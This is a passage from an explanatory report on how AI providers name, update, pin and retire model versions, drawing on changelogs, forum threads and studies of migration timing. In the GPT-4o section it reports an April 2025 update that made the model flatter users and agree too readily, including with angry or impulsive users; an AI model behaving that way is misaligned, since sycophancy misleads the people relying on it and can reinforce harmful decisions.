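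They also compared some releases of Debian and some of Red Hat, another version of Linux, and found few vulnerabilities in common. This seems to support staggering updates, but it also seems to conflict with the OpenBSD result. The difference may come partly from the records, because a database entry lists the releases that somebody has reported as affected, and people may not check releases that have lost support. Ozment and Schechter examined the code itself, so their study is better evidence of whether two releases share a fault. Neither study tested whether one attack would work unchanged on both systems, and neither could count undiscovered vulnerabilities.

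Several cryptocurrencies began as altered versions of Bitcoin's code, and their developers have to import its fixes. A more recent study, *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022), tracked 47 vulnerabilities through five of these currencies, including Litecoin and Dogecoin, and found delays of several months to a few years. Dash was among the faster ones, but still usually took 200 to 400 days. Some currencies' developers seemed to import fixes in batches on their own schedule, so several old vulnerabilities disappeared at once. Until a currency imported a fix, it remained exposed to a vulnerability that Bitcoin's developers had already repaired in code any attacker could read.

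## Dated snapshots of AI models

A program that uses an AI provider's model sends requests through an *API*, an interface for other programs, and names a model in each request. The customer's control over versions depends on whether that name always refers to the same model.

### What happens when a program calls a model

In early January 2026, a program could reach OpenAI's small voice model by the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` or by the name of a snapshot, `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. Both names led to the same model. On 13 January OpenAI pointed the alias to a snapshot from 15 December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. From then on, two programs that had behaved identically could get different answers:

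1. Each program sent its request as before, with the same model name as the day before.
2. OpenAI's servers looked up the name. The alias now led to the December snapshot, and the dated name still led to the October one.
3. The selected model produced the answer.

The reply also includes the exact version used, according to a copy of older OpenAI documentation. A customer who records it can later work out when an alias moved. Otherwise the date can be hard to find. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked when `gpt-4o` had started pointing to its current snapshot. One answer listed where each alias pointed, but not when it had switched.

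Customers who use an alias still get updates after a lag, but the provider chooses how long it is. The table gives four examples. The Gemini dates come from Google's API changelog.

| Alias | New model behind it | Model released | Alias switched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-realtime-mini` | December 2025 snapshot | 15 December 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 29 days |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 35 days |
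| `gemini-pro-latest` | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 64 days |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | None |

During the 29 days in the first row, customers who called the December snapshot by name were its early adopters. If they had found a serious fault, OpenAI could have left the alias unchanged. The last row had no such period, because Google released the model and switched the alias on the same day. In all four cases, everyone who used the alias switched on the same day, like companies with the same Windows deferral.

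### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google name their models

OpenAI's `chat-latest`, which points to the model ChatGPT currently uses, changes the most often. OpenAI released it on 5 May 2026 and had changed the model behind it five times by 24 November, or about once every six weeks. On 28 May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API together. A company whose program calls `chat-latest` can therefore get a new fault at about the same time as people using ChatGPT. OpenAI recommends its other models for programs in regular use.

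A model name with a version number doesn't always refer to a fixed model. OpenAI released `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` and two months later, on 10 February 2026, pointed that name to a newer model. *Feature Request*, a post on the company's forum, asked for a dated snapshot of the earlier `gpt-5-chat-latest` so that researchers could publish reproducible results. OpenAI's changelog lists its newest main models, such as `gpt-6.2-astra`, under names without dates and doesn't indicate whether those names are aliases.

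Anthropic's model names since the Claude 4.6 generation, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, have no date either, but each identifies a single fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change a snapshot's weights (the numbers learned in training) or configuration, and gives any updated version a new name. Anthropic calls the belief that these names are aliases a common misconception. The mistake is understandable, because the older name `claude-haiku-4-5` looks similar but is an alias for that model's most recent dated snapshot, `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`.

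Anthropic's older aliases seem to have moved very little. In 2025 the company typically pointed an alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, according to its *Models overview*. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only release since Claude 3 for which *Model deprecations* lists two dated snapshots. Each of the others has one, so its alias had no newer snapshot to move to. With the newer fixed names, customers change models only when they edit the name, at least until Anthropic retires the model.

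Google labels its model names stable, preview, latest or experimental. In July 2026, it recommended that most production apps use a specific stable model, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, and said that stable models "usually don't change". On 8 October it began sending requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

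These stable names became aliases when Google deprecated the models. A customer who deliberately stayed on Gemini 3.7 Flash now shares a model with those who moved to 3.8 on the day it came out, even though neither has edited anything. Unlike a plain shutdown, the rerouting keeps most programs running, but it removes the variety that customers had created by updating at different times.

Even a dated name does not guarantee that a Google model will stay the same. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` in its paid API on 4 April 2025. On 6 May, it pointed that name to a newer preview, and by 26 June it was redirecting requests to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer who chose the dated name to avoid changes would have used three models in under three months.

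### Upgrade settings on Azure

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, also sells access to OpenAI's models, but there the customer can choose when a version changes. The customer creates a *deployment*, a named connection to a model, and the program sends its requests to that. Each standard deployment has one of three upgrade settings, which Microsoft describes as follows:

| Setting | When Azure adopts a new default version | When the deployment's version retires |
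|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to each new default | Moves to the new default | Moves to the current default |
| Upgrade at expiry | Stays on its version | Moves to a newer version |
| Opt out | Stays on its version | Stops working |

Microsoft tells customers at least two weeks before it changes the default model version. Deployments set to follow the default then upgrade within two weeks of the change, according to Microsoft's *Working with Azure OpenAI models* (2024). This can spread the upgrades over several days. Customers can also return to the previous version until it retires, which helps if a problem appears only after the switch.

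Because each deployment has its own update setting, a company can use deployments much as it would use update rings in Windows. For example, an insurer that uses a model to sort incoming claims could let a test deployment move to each new default, compare its decisions with those of the main deployment, and upgrade the main one by hand when satisfied. The main deployment would need to be set either to opt out of automatic upgrades or to upgrade only when its current version expires.

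It is less clear what happens to customers who never choose a setting. Microsoft's 2024 documentation treats an empty setting as upgrade at expiry, but a Microsoft employee, answering a question from Gusain (2024) in *Version update*, said the default was to upgrade to each new default version. The employee may have been describing a particular tool for creating deployments, so the default could depend on how the customer created the deployment. If customers are upgraded to each new default version, everyone who ignored the setting would move within the same two weeks.

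### The Silent Updates scorecard

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared what nine AI providers tell their customers about versions and changes. The nine were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its scorecard has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety tests, worth up to 37 points in total. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

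One person scored the providers from public documents and ordinary API access, recording a source and a quotation for each answer. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers again. Three results bear directly on pinning:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
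| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |

Four of the nine providers show a version in the model name but document no snapshot that customers can pin. The models behind those names may still be fixed, since the scorecard measures only what providers disclose, but customers who need a fixed version can't rely on that.

The third result matters to anyone trying to keep two systems on different versions. Suppose a hospital drafts letters with a model it calls by alias and checks them with a dated snapshot. If the alias currently points to that same snapshot, both systems run the same model, and an error in the drafts is more likely to get past the check. At seven of the nine providers, the hospital could not look this up in a published list. It would have to look for the exact version in the model's replies, if they included it.

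DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has repeatedly changed the model behind the name `deepseek-chat`, which has been available since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months, or roughly one every two months. A program written in the first month could have used all ten without any change to its code.

One of those changes also reduced variety by moving customers of two different models onto one. DeepSeek had a separate name for its programming model, `deepseek-coder`. In 2024 it released DeepSeek V2.5, which combined general and coding abilities. It kept both names so that existing programs would continue to work, but upgraded both to the new model. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a customer who wanted to keep an older one could run it independently, but would have to provide the hardware.

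Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven companies that host other developers' models. Replicate offered the strongest form of pinning. It identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a code calculated from the files themselves that changes if the files do. Customers of the nine providers have to trust the model name, because none of the nine lets outsiders check that the model answering a request is the one the provider tested.

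### How many applications pin a version

The best available figures come from studies of open-source code. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) looked for *code smells* in 200 Python projects that call language models. Code smells are habits that make software less reliable or harder to maintain but aren't outright bugs. One was calling a model without pinning its version, for example by writing `gpt-4o` instead of `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`.

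Their program found unpinned calls in 72 of the 200 projects, or 36%. It raised 2,472 such alerts, an average of 34 per affected project, which suggests that developers choose a name once and copy it throughout the code. The researchers checked 23 alerts by hand, and 22 were correct.

The other 64% may not all pin their models, because the program reads the code without running it and could miss a model name that the project reads from a settings file. Mahmoudi and colleagues did not measure how many unpinned calls it missed. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 692 projects by the same group, evaluated a later version of the program. Across nine kinds of code smell, that version found 71.8% of the cases that people had identified by hand, and 91.3% of its alerts were correct.

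If the first program also missed about a quarter of the unpinned calls, the true share of affected projects would be above 36%, but probably not far above, because a project with 34 such calls counts as affected even if the program finds only one. In newer code, names like `claude-sonnet-4-6` can make the reported share too high, because a program that treats every dateless name as an alias would report these fixed versions as unpinned.

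The sample may also differ from the software that companies run. Half of the 200 projects came from an earlier study, and the researchers found the other half by searching GitHub for recently updated Python projects with more than 20 stars, a measure of popularity. The sample includes no commercial programs and no programs in other languages. A bank with formal rules for changing its software may pin far more often than a volunteer project, and a small company may pin less often.

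The count also gives a project with ten users the same weight as one with a million. Drawing the curve F for an AI model requires knowing what share of its requests goes to each version each day. The OpenAI and Google changelogs record when a model name moved to a different version, but not how many requests used that name.

Indirect evidence suggests that some customers stay on old models for a long time. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. In September 2026 it restricted the 2.5 models to existing users, partly to keep enough capacity for their work. Google did not say how many customers were still using these models, which were more than a year old, but there were evidently enough for it to plan around them.

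### Coding agents

A *coding agent* is a program that uses a language model to write, test and change software. Many programmers use whichever model the agent suggests, so the agent's developer in effect chooses the version for them.

In Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, a programmer can select a model by an alias that points to the recommended version. These aliases "update over time", according to the documentation, which Abraham and Bucknall quote. OpenAI took a similar approach in May 2025 when it released `codex-mini-latest` for its own agent, Codex. A programmer cannot tell from such a name which model wrote a particular piece of code.

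A tool's default model can change even when no alias is involved. Google's CodeMender, which finds and repairs security holes, used Gemini 3.5 Flash by default in late August 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. By 23 November the default was Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to a later entry from Google. A team that never chose a model would have changed models at least once in those three months. A team that wanted a different model could name it in the command, as with `--model gemini-4-neon`.

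A lockfile doesn't keep the model from changing if the agent requests it by alias, because the provider can change which model the alias points to. Two programmers with identical lockfiles could then get different results if one runs the agent on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A company that wants to control when the model changes also has to request it by its dated name, and record that name beside the code the agent produced.

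An alias switch matters more when one agent writes code and another reviews it, because if both use the same alias, they change models together. A new model that overlooks a certain kind of security hole may then introduce one and approve it. If the company pinned the reviewer to the earlier snapshot for a few weeks, the reviewer might still catch the mistake, provided the old model did not have the same weakness.

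### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in AI models with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

The result for programming looked even worse. The researchers gave both versions 50 easy exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and submitted the unedited replies to its automatic checker. The share that ran successfully fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

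Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the test had measured a change in formatting. The June version tended to wrap its code in marks that make a chatbot display it neatly. The checker tried to run those marks as part of the program and failed. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, and the June code then did better than the March code.

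The objection is right about GPT-4's ability, but the change could break a customer's software. A program that ran each reply directly, as the checker did, would have worked in March and mostly failed in June. Each newly failing exercise was a negative flip for that program, even if the code inside the marks was better. The same change was harmless or even helpful for a person copying code out of a chat window.

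OpenAI offered the March and June versions of GPT-4 as dated snapshots, so the researchers could compare them directly. Customers could also test the June version before moving to it. However, Azure's standard policy at the time was to upgrade a deployment when the default version changed, and Microsoft gave the move from the March to the June version as an example. Customers who had not chosen another policy could all have encountered the new formatting at about the same time.

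OpenAI has since told developers to expect such differences. Its *Backward compatibility* classes changes in how a model responds to prompts as backward-compatible, meaning they don't count as breaking the API. It advises customers who need consistent results to pin a version and run their own tests.

### The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users excessively. It praised poor ideas and agreed too readily with users, including when they were angry or acting on impulse. By OpenAI's account, it began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

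ChatGPT users could not postpone the update or stay on the previous GPT-4o, though subscribers could pick a different model. In the lag rule, F reached 1 within about a day, so withdrawing the update after four days came too late to spare any regular user of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, but not all of them used GPT-4o that weekend.

For programs that used the API, exposure depended on the name in the request:

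| Name in the request | Model behind the name | Exposed to the April update? |
|---|---|---|
| `chatgpt-4o-latest` | The GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT | Probably |
| `gpt-4o` | Snapshot of August 2024 | Almost certainly not |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Snapshot of November 2024 | No, if OpenAI kept it fixed as documented |

The first answer is only "probably" because OpenAI's account of the incident concerns ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation said that `chatgpt-4o-latest` continuously followed the chatbot's version, but also that OpenAI updated the API model when there were significant changes, so it is not certain that the April version reached the API before OpenAI withdrew it.

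Indirect but fairly strong evidence suggests that programs using the `gpt-4o` alias never received the update. The list of aliases on OpenAI's forum includes a model dated June 2025, so it must date from after the incident, and it still has `gpt-4o` pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. The programs would have received the update only if OpenAI had moved the alias forward in April and then back again. They were running an older model than the newest dated snapshot, so the alias left its users further behind than some customers who had pinned.

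Dated snapshots therefore probably protected their users, because the fault was new and came with a model update. It is less clear that a slower rollout would have protected ChatGPT users. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group of them, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. Early adopters can warn others about a fault only if they recognise it as one, and people may not think to report a compliment.

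The complaints came after the full release, when people could compare their conversations publicly and see how widely the model was praising users. Chatbot users still have little way to check whether a change in tone comes from a new version. Seven of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined also run a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated snapshot it was using.

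## Retirement dates that move AI customers together

An old version of Windows keeps running after support ends, but a retired AI model stops working, even for customers who have pinned it. Retirement therefore limits how long any customer can delay an update, and the limit is the same for everyone on the same snapshot. Customers who leave early can pick their own day. Those still using the model at the deadline all lose it at once, however carefully they had staggered their earlier updates.

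### Notice periods and lifetimes

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, meaning those past the preview stage. The minimum is three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model. These dates seem to fall one year after release.

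Google's retirement rules are looser. Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new users a month before that date. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that, for the Gemini API, Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for stable models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

The table shows how long some snapshots and stable models lasted. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the count starts at the date in the model's name, which can be a few days before release.

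| Model | End date | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0613` | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 days | 184 days |
| `claude-3-haiku-20240307` | 20 April 2026 | 774 days | 60 days |
| `o1-2024-12-17` | 23 October 2026 | 675 days | 184 days |
| `gemini-2.0-flash-001` | 1 June 2026 | 481 days | 103 days |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 30 November 2026 | 427 days | 61 days |
| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | 5 August 2026 | 365 days | 61 days |
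| `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06` | 23 July 2026 | 290 days | 92 days |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | 8 October 2026 (rerouted) | 56 days | None |

In January 2026, customers could avoid OpenAI's alias switch by pinning the `gpt-realtime-mini` snapshot, which gave them about six more months.

Google's recent stable models have been available for the shortest time. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 as its most capable model. On 1 December it announced that it would send all Argon requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A company that spent a month testing Argon before adopting it could have used it for about a month.

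Customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had little warning either. On 18 September Google wrote that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Google gave notice for 2.5 Pro 45 days later, on 2 November, and began rerouting requests to the replacement model 29 days after that. Google's list of incompatible changes in the replacement included different rules for calling outside functions and the removal of some settings. Some programs therefore needed new code even though Google still accepted the old model name.

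### Five snapshots with one successor

On 14 January 2027 OpenAI will retire five snapshots: two of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, and one each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. It recommends `gpt-6-luna` as the replacement for all five.

Suppose each of the five models has a fifth of these customers. The sum of squared shares, which measures concentration in the variance formula, is then 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If every customer follows the advice, the sum rises to 1. If 70% follow it and the rest divide equally among three other models, the sum is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.52.

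The starting figure of 0.2 probably overstates the variety, because two snapshots of GPT-4o released three months apart are likely to share many faults. Other customers will have used the successor by January, so some of its early problems may already be known. But a fault that nobody has noticed by then could affect customers who had been on five different models.

OpenAI's retirements on 11 December 2026 do less to concentrate customers. Six snapshots end that day, and OpenAI recommends `gpt-6.1-sol` for four of them, `gpt-6.1-terra` for one and `gpt-6-luna` for one. If the six had equal shares and everyone followed the advice, the sum of squared shares would rise from 0.17 to 0.5. A provider can evidently retire several models on one day without recommending the same replacement for all of them.

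OpenAI announced the January retirements on 14 October, 92 days ahead, although it promises six months' notice for generally available models. Three months would be enough for specialised variants, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general-purpose models. OpenAI's deprecations page gives no reason for the shorter notice.

Some customers have *fine-tuned* a model (trained it further on their own examples). Fine-tuned versions retire with the model they came from, so this source of variety disappears on the same date. Replacing them will be difficult, because on 6 January 2027 OpenAI will stop its remaining fine-tuning customers from starting new training jobs. In July 2026, a developer on OpenAI's forum listed the chat models that OpenAI had not yet scheduled for retirement and marked only four as open to fine-tuning. All four are among the five that retire on 14 January.

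A second provider may not help much in January. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, eight days after the OpenAI models. A company that uses GPT-4o and keeps Claude Opus 4.5 as its backup will have to replace both over the Christmas holidays, unless it started early. Nothing suggests that the two companies coordinated the dates, and such overlaps are common when models last a year or two and several are retired each quarter.

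### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI shut down a large group of older models at once. It had announced this about six months earlier in an email, reproduced in a thread on its forum, *Deprecation notice* (2026). The email listed 18 models that would end on 23 July and 11 that would end on 23 October, along with fine-tuned versions of several older models. OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to improve reliability and simplify model selection", so reducing variety was part of the purpose.

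The October list included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. `gpt-4-0613` was nearly two years older than `o4-mini-2025-04-16`, but both had the same retirement date. Customers who had adopted new models at very different times therefore shared a deadline.

The announcement also contained mistakes. It named the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it, and it included a preview model that, according to developers in the thread, OpenAI had already switched off in March. It initially listed an embedding model (a model that turns text into numbers for searching) that OpenAI was not retiring. Two weeks before the deadline, Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted 17 affected names and said that OpenAI's page contradicted itself.

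OpenAI retired the models on the planned date. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported the retirement four days later in the Brazilian magazine BIT, and the models have since disappeared from OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements. The number of programs that failed that day is not public. The best guide is what happened after earlier retirements, and Kim's study, which ended in September 2026, covers several with about the same notice.

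### When applications move to a new model

Kim measured how many applications changed models before the deadline and how many afterwards. The evidence came from GitHub, where programmers publish code. Each saved change there, called a *commit*, has a date and a short message describing it. The study had three stages:

1. Kim searched for messages that combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". This produced 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026.
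2. A program matched the commits to retirement dates published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It discarded those that moved a project *to* the model in question, such as a move from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.
3. Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be genuine moves away from the model. Errors were more common among commits from before a shutdown, so Kim adjusted the results to allow for this.

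Before the adjustment, 72% of the moves came after the shutdown date. The adjustment raised the estimate to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Of the late moves, 9% came within a week after the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

Among the genuine late moves in the sample, the two readers classed only 40% as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mentioned failure, and 14% as updates to lists of models. The evidence is therefore weaker for the claim in Kim's abstract that the late moves came after the application had started to fail. If those proportions hold generally, repairs after the shutdown make up about a third of all moves (0.82 × 0.40), which is still a lot for an event with a published date.

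The search may have inflated the late share. One of its terms was `model_not_found`, an error that a program normally gets only after a model has been retired. A programmer who changed models two months early would have had less reason to mention retirement in the message. On the other hand, the study could not count abandoned projects that broke and never recovered. It also covered only public code, and a bank's engineers may watch retirement dates more closely than hobbyists do.

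Customers who have not switched models by the retirement date all lose the old one on the same day. Their programs then fail together, which staggered updates should prevent. These customers move to the new model over several months, because they repair their programs at different times.

Some of these outages went unnoticed. In about 8% of the genuine moves that the readers examined, the program had hidden the error, for example by returning an empty result or an apology. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

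Most repairs were small. The typical application that only sends prompts needed six new lines of code, while fine-tuned applications needed nearly 700. Changing the model name in the code wasn't always enough, because some new models reject settings that the old ones accepted. Anthropic's recent models, for instance, return an error if a request sets a non-default *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. A customer who has put off changing models for two years can run into several such differences at once.

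Of the 118 moves that both readers agreed were genuine, only six had messages that gave pinning to a dated snapshot as the cause of trouble. Writing the model's name directly into the program was much more common, and 94% of the projects had to edit source code to change it. OpenAI now lets programs look up a model's shutdown date, so a company could have its testing system raise an alarm a month ahead. Kim argues that such a check would have prevented most of the late moves.

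### Longer notice

Kim found that customers with longer notice were more likely to move in time. After the adjustment, 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The differences between individual retirements were larger. These figures are unadjusted:

| Retired model or service | Notice | Moves made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
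| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 days | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 days | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

Kim estimated the effect with a logistic regression, which relates the notice period to the *odds* of a late move (late moves divided by timely ones). Each time the notice period grows by a factor of about 2.7, the odds fall by roughly three quarters. If 89% of customers moved late with 60 days' notice, the odds would be about 8 to 1. Tripling the notice to 180 days would cut the odds to about 1.8 to 1, meaning about 65% of customers would move late.

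This estimate is less precise than it looks. The regression used thousands of commits, but everyone affected by one retirement had the same notice, so there were effectively only 13 cases to compare. Across those 13, the link between notice and lateness was moderate and could have arisen by chance (p = 0.06). Much of the contrast comes from the Assistants API, a service for building chatbots and the only case in the table with a full year's notice. It was also a different sort of retirement, because leaving it meant rewriting part of the program instead of changing a name. Developers may have started early because the job was bigger.

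Six months' notice isn't enough to get most projects to move in time. In three of the study's four retirements with 179 to 183 days' notice, about 80% or more of the moves were late, and in the fourth, 59% were. If the 23 October shutdown, which had 184 days' notice, went the same way, most of the projects that move will have done so after the old models were shut down.

Short notice also bunched the fixes together. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, the number of fixes was 25 times the weekly average of the previous eight weeks. For the Assistants API, it roughly doubled. The first increase is so large partly because hardly anyone had moved beforehand, but it is consistent with many customers discovering the same problem within a few days.

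There was no such jump when Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026. The number of fixes the following week was only 1.3 times the earlier average. Between February and July, projects left the model at a steady rate of about 23 to 29 a week, with a small dip after Google postponed the shutdown from 31 March. Kim dates the postponement to early March, but Google's changelog includes the June date in an entry for 18 February.

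A vague or movable deadline may have spread out customers' moves, which would make them less likely to fail together. Kim gives two other possible explanations for the steady rate: Google may have switched the model off gradually, or the projects in the sample may not have depended on it much. GitHub's limit on search results also affected Gemini 2.0 Flash more than any other retirement, cutting off the busiest months. That could flatten a real peak, so the steady rate is weak evidence that the moves were spread out.

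### Where the customers go

Only 8% of the moves that named a new model went to a different provider. About 70% stayed with the provider that had retired the old model, typically going to its recommended successor. Customers whose programs had broken were no more likely to leave. In the forum thread, several developers threatened to go elsewhere after OpenAI's announcement, but Kim's figures suggest that few developers who threaten to leave do so.

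Another 16% added a second provider. This can do more to keep projects from failing together than choosing between two versions of one model, provided that the program can switch when the first provider fails. But having such a switch did not make projects quicker to react to a retirement, and 70% of those that already had one still changed the retired name late.

Experience didn't seem to help projects move on time either. Kim identified 85 projects that had been through two or more retirements. They made 73% of their moves late both the first time and on later occasions, although they repaired the damage sooner on the later ones. With so few projects, Kim could have missed a modest improvement.

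### Later dates on other clouds

The same snapshot can retire on different dates depending on where a customer buys it. Anthropic's dates apply to its own API and to several cloud services it operates. Amazon Bedrock, which sells models from many developers through Amazon's cloud business AWS, sets its own dates, as does Google for the Claude models it manages.

AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives these dates for Claude models in most of the regions where Bedrock offered them:

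| Model | Anthropic's date | Bedrock's date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 143 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 121 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 156 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 129 days |

Retirement dates can also vary by region within Bedrock. AWS scheduled the end of Claude 3 Haiku for 13 November 2026 in Mumbai, Seoul, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo, and for 27 November in central Canada. In Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore, both snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were due to stay available until 13 November, more than a year after Anthropic had retired them.

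This spreads one retirement over several months. If a fault in Claude Sonnet 5.5, the recommended successor to Sonnet 4.5, is discovered in January 2027, a Bedrock customer can still be on the old model while a direct customer of Anthropic can't. But the separation depends on where customers bought the model, and few will have chosen a cloud for its retirement dates.

The extra time has conditions. For at least the last three months, the model's developer can charge more. New customers can't start using a model that is due to retire, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. Anyone who keeps an old model as a spare could lose it this way, and would need to send it a few requests every week or so to keep it available.

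Bedrock also creates common deadlines. On 30 September 2026 AWS announced that it would retire 26 models from nine developers, including Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google, on 30 March 2027. A customer who had divided its work among three of these developers to avoid depending on one could lose all three models on the same day. The customer could still run the models on another host, because their weights are public.

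Large customers may be able to pay to keep using a model after its retirement date. OpenAI says some developers can do this by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. AWS allows for private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer. Neither company publishes a price or a list of eligible models. An insurer with millions of requests a day has a better chance of getting such a deal than a small clinic does.

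Developers who complain may sometimes get a postponement too. OpenAI's list for July 2026 included the March 2025 snapshot of a text-to-speech model. Developers in the forum thread asked OpenAI to keep it, because the December 2025 snapshot did not follow instructions properly. OpenAI's schedule now lists 6 January 2027 as the March snapshot's end date. The December snapshot ends the same day and has the same recommended replacement, so the two groups of customers will lose their separate versions together.

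### The withdrawal of June 2026

Planned retirements usually remove old models, but on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take down its two newest and most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

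The two models were probably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has promised not to retire either before 9 June 2027. Its other dates of this kind seem to fall a year after release. If this one does too, customers had had the models for three days, and few could have come to depend on them so soon.

Anthropic's deprecation history has no entry for the withdrawal, so it is unclear whether requests to the two model names failed or went to another model. There is also no public count of the customers affected. Pinning could not have kept the withdrawn models available, because a pin works only while the provider still serves the model.

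Customers who had stayed on an older model should have been unaffected, since the order covered only the two newest models. An operator who waited 30 days before adopting any new model would have switched to Fable 5 on about 9 July, after it was available again. The risk fell on the customers who updated fastest, whereas a planned retirement takes the model away from those who update slowest.

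## What a pinned AI model leaves unpinned

While a provider still serves a pinned snapshot, the model's weights stay the same, but its answers also depend on the instructions it receives, the filters that check its output and the computers it runs on. The provider can change any of these without changing the model's name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls such changes *version drift*. It calls replacing or removing the model behind a name *product drift*, which covers Google's rerouted models and the retirements. After either kind of change, someone who has tested a model for unfair decisions can't be sure the results still apply.

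### The parts of an AI service

Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into three layers. The *model layer* is the weights, including the precision at which the provider stores them. The *system layer* is the components around the model, such as prompts, filters and routing. The *surface layer* covers differences between products built on one model, such as a chatbot behaving differently from the API. Abraham and Bucknall don't list serving software or agent programs, so the table places those two by analogy.

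| Part | What it does | Layer | Who can choose when it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | System | API customers, who write their own; not app users |
| Safety filters | Block some requests and answers | System | Usually neither |
| Routing | Sends each request to a particular server | System | Neither |
| Retrieval | Finds documents for the model to use | System | API customers who run their own search; otherwise neither |
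| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits store each weight | Model | Neither |
| Serving software | Runs the model and selects each word | System | Neither |
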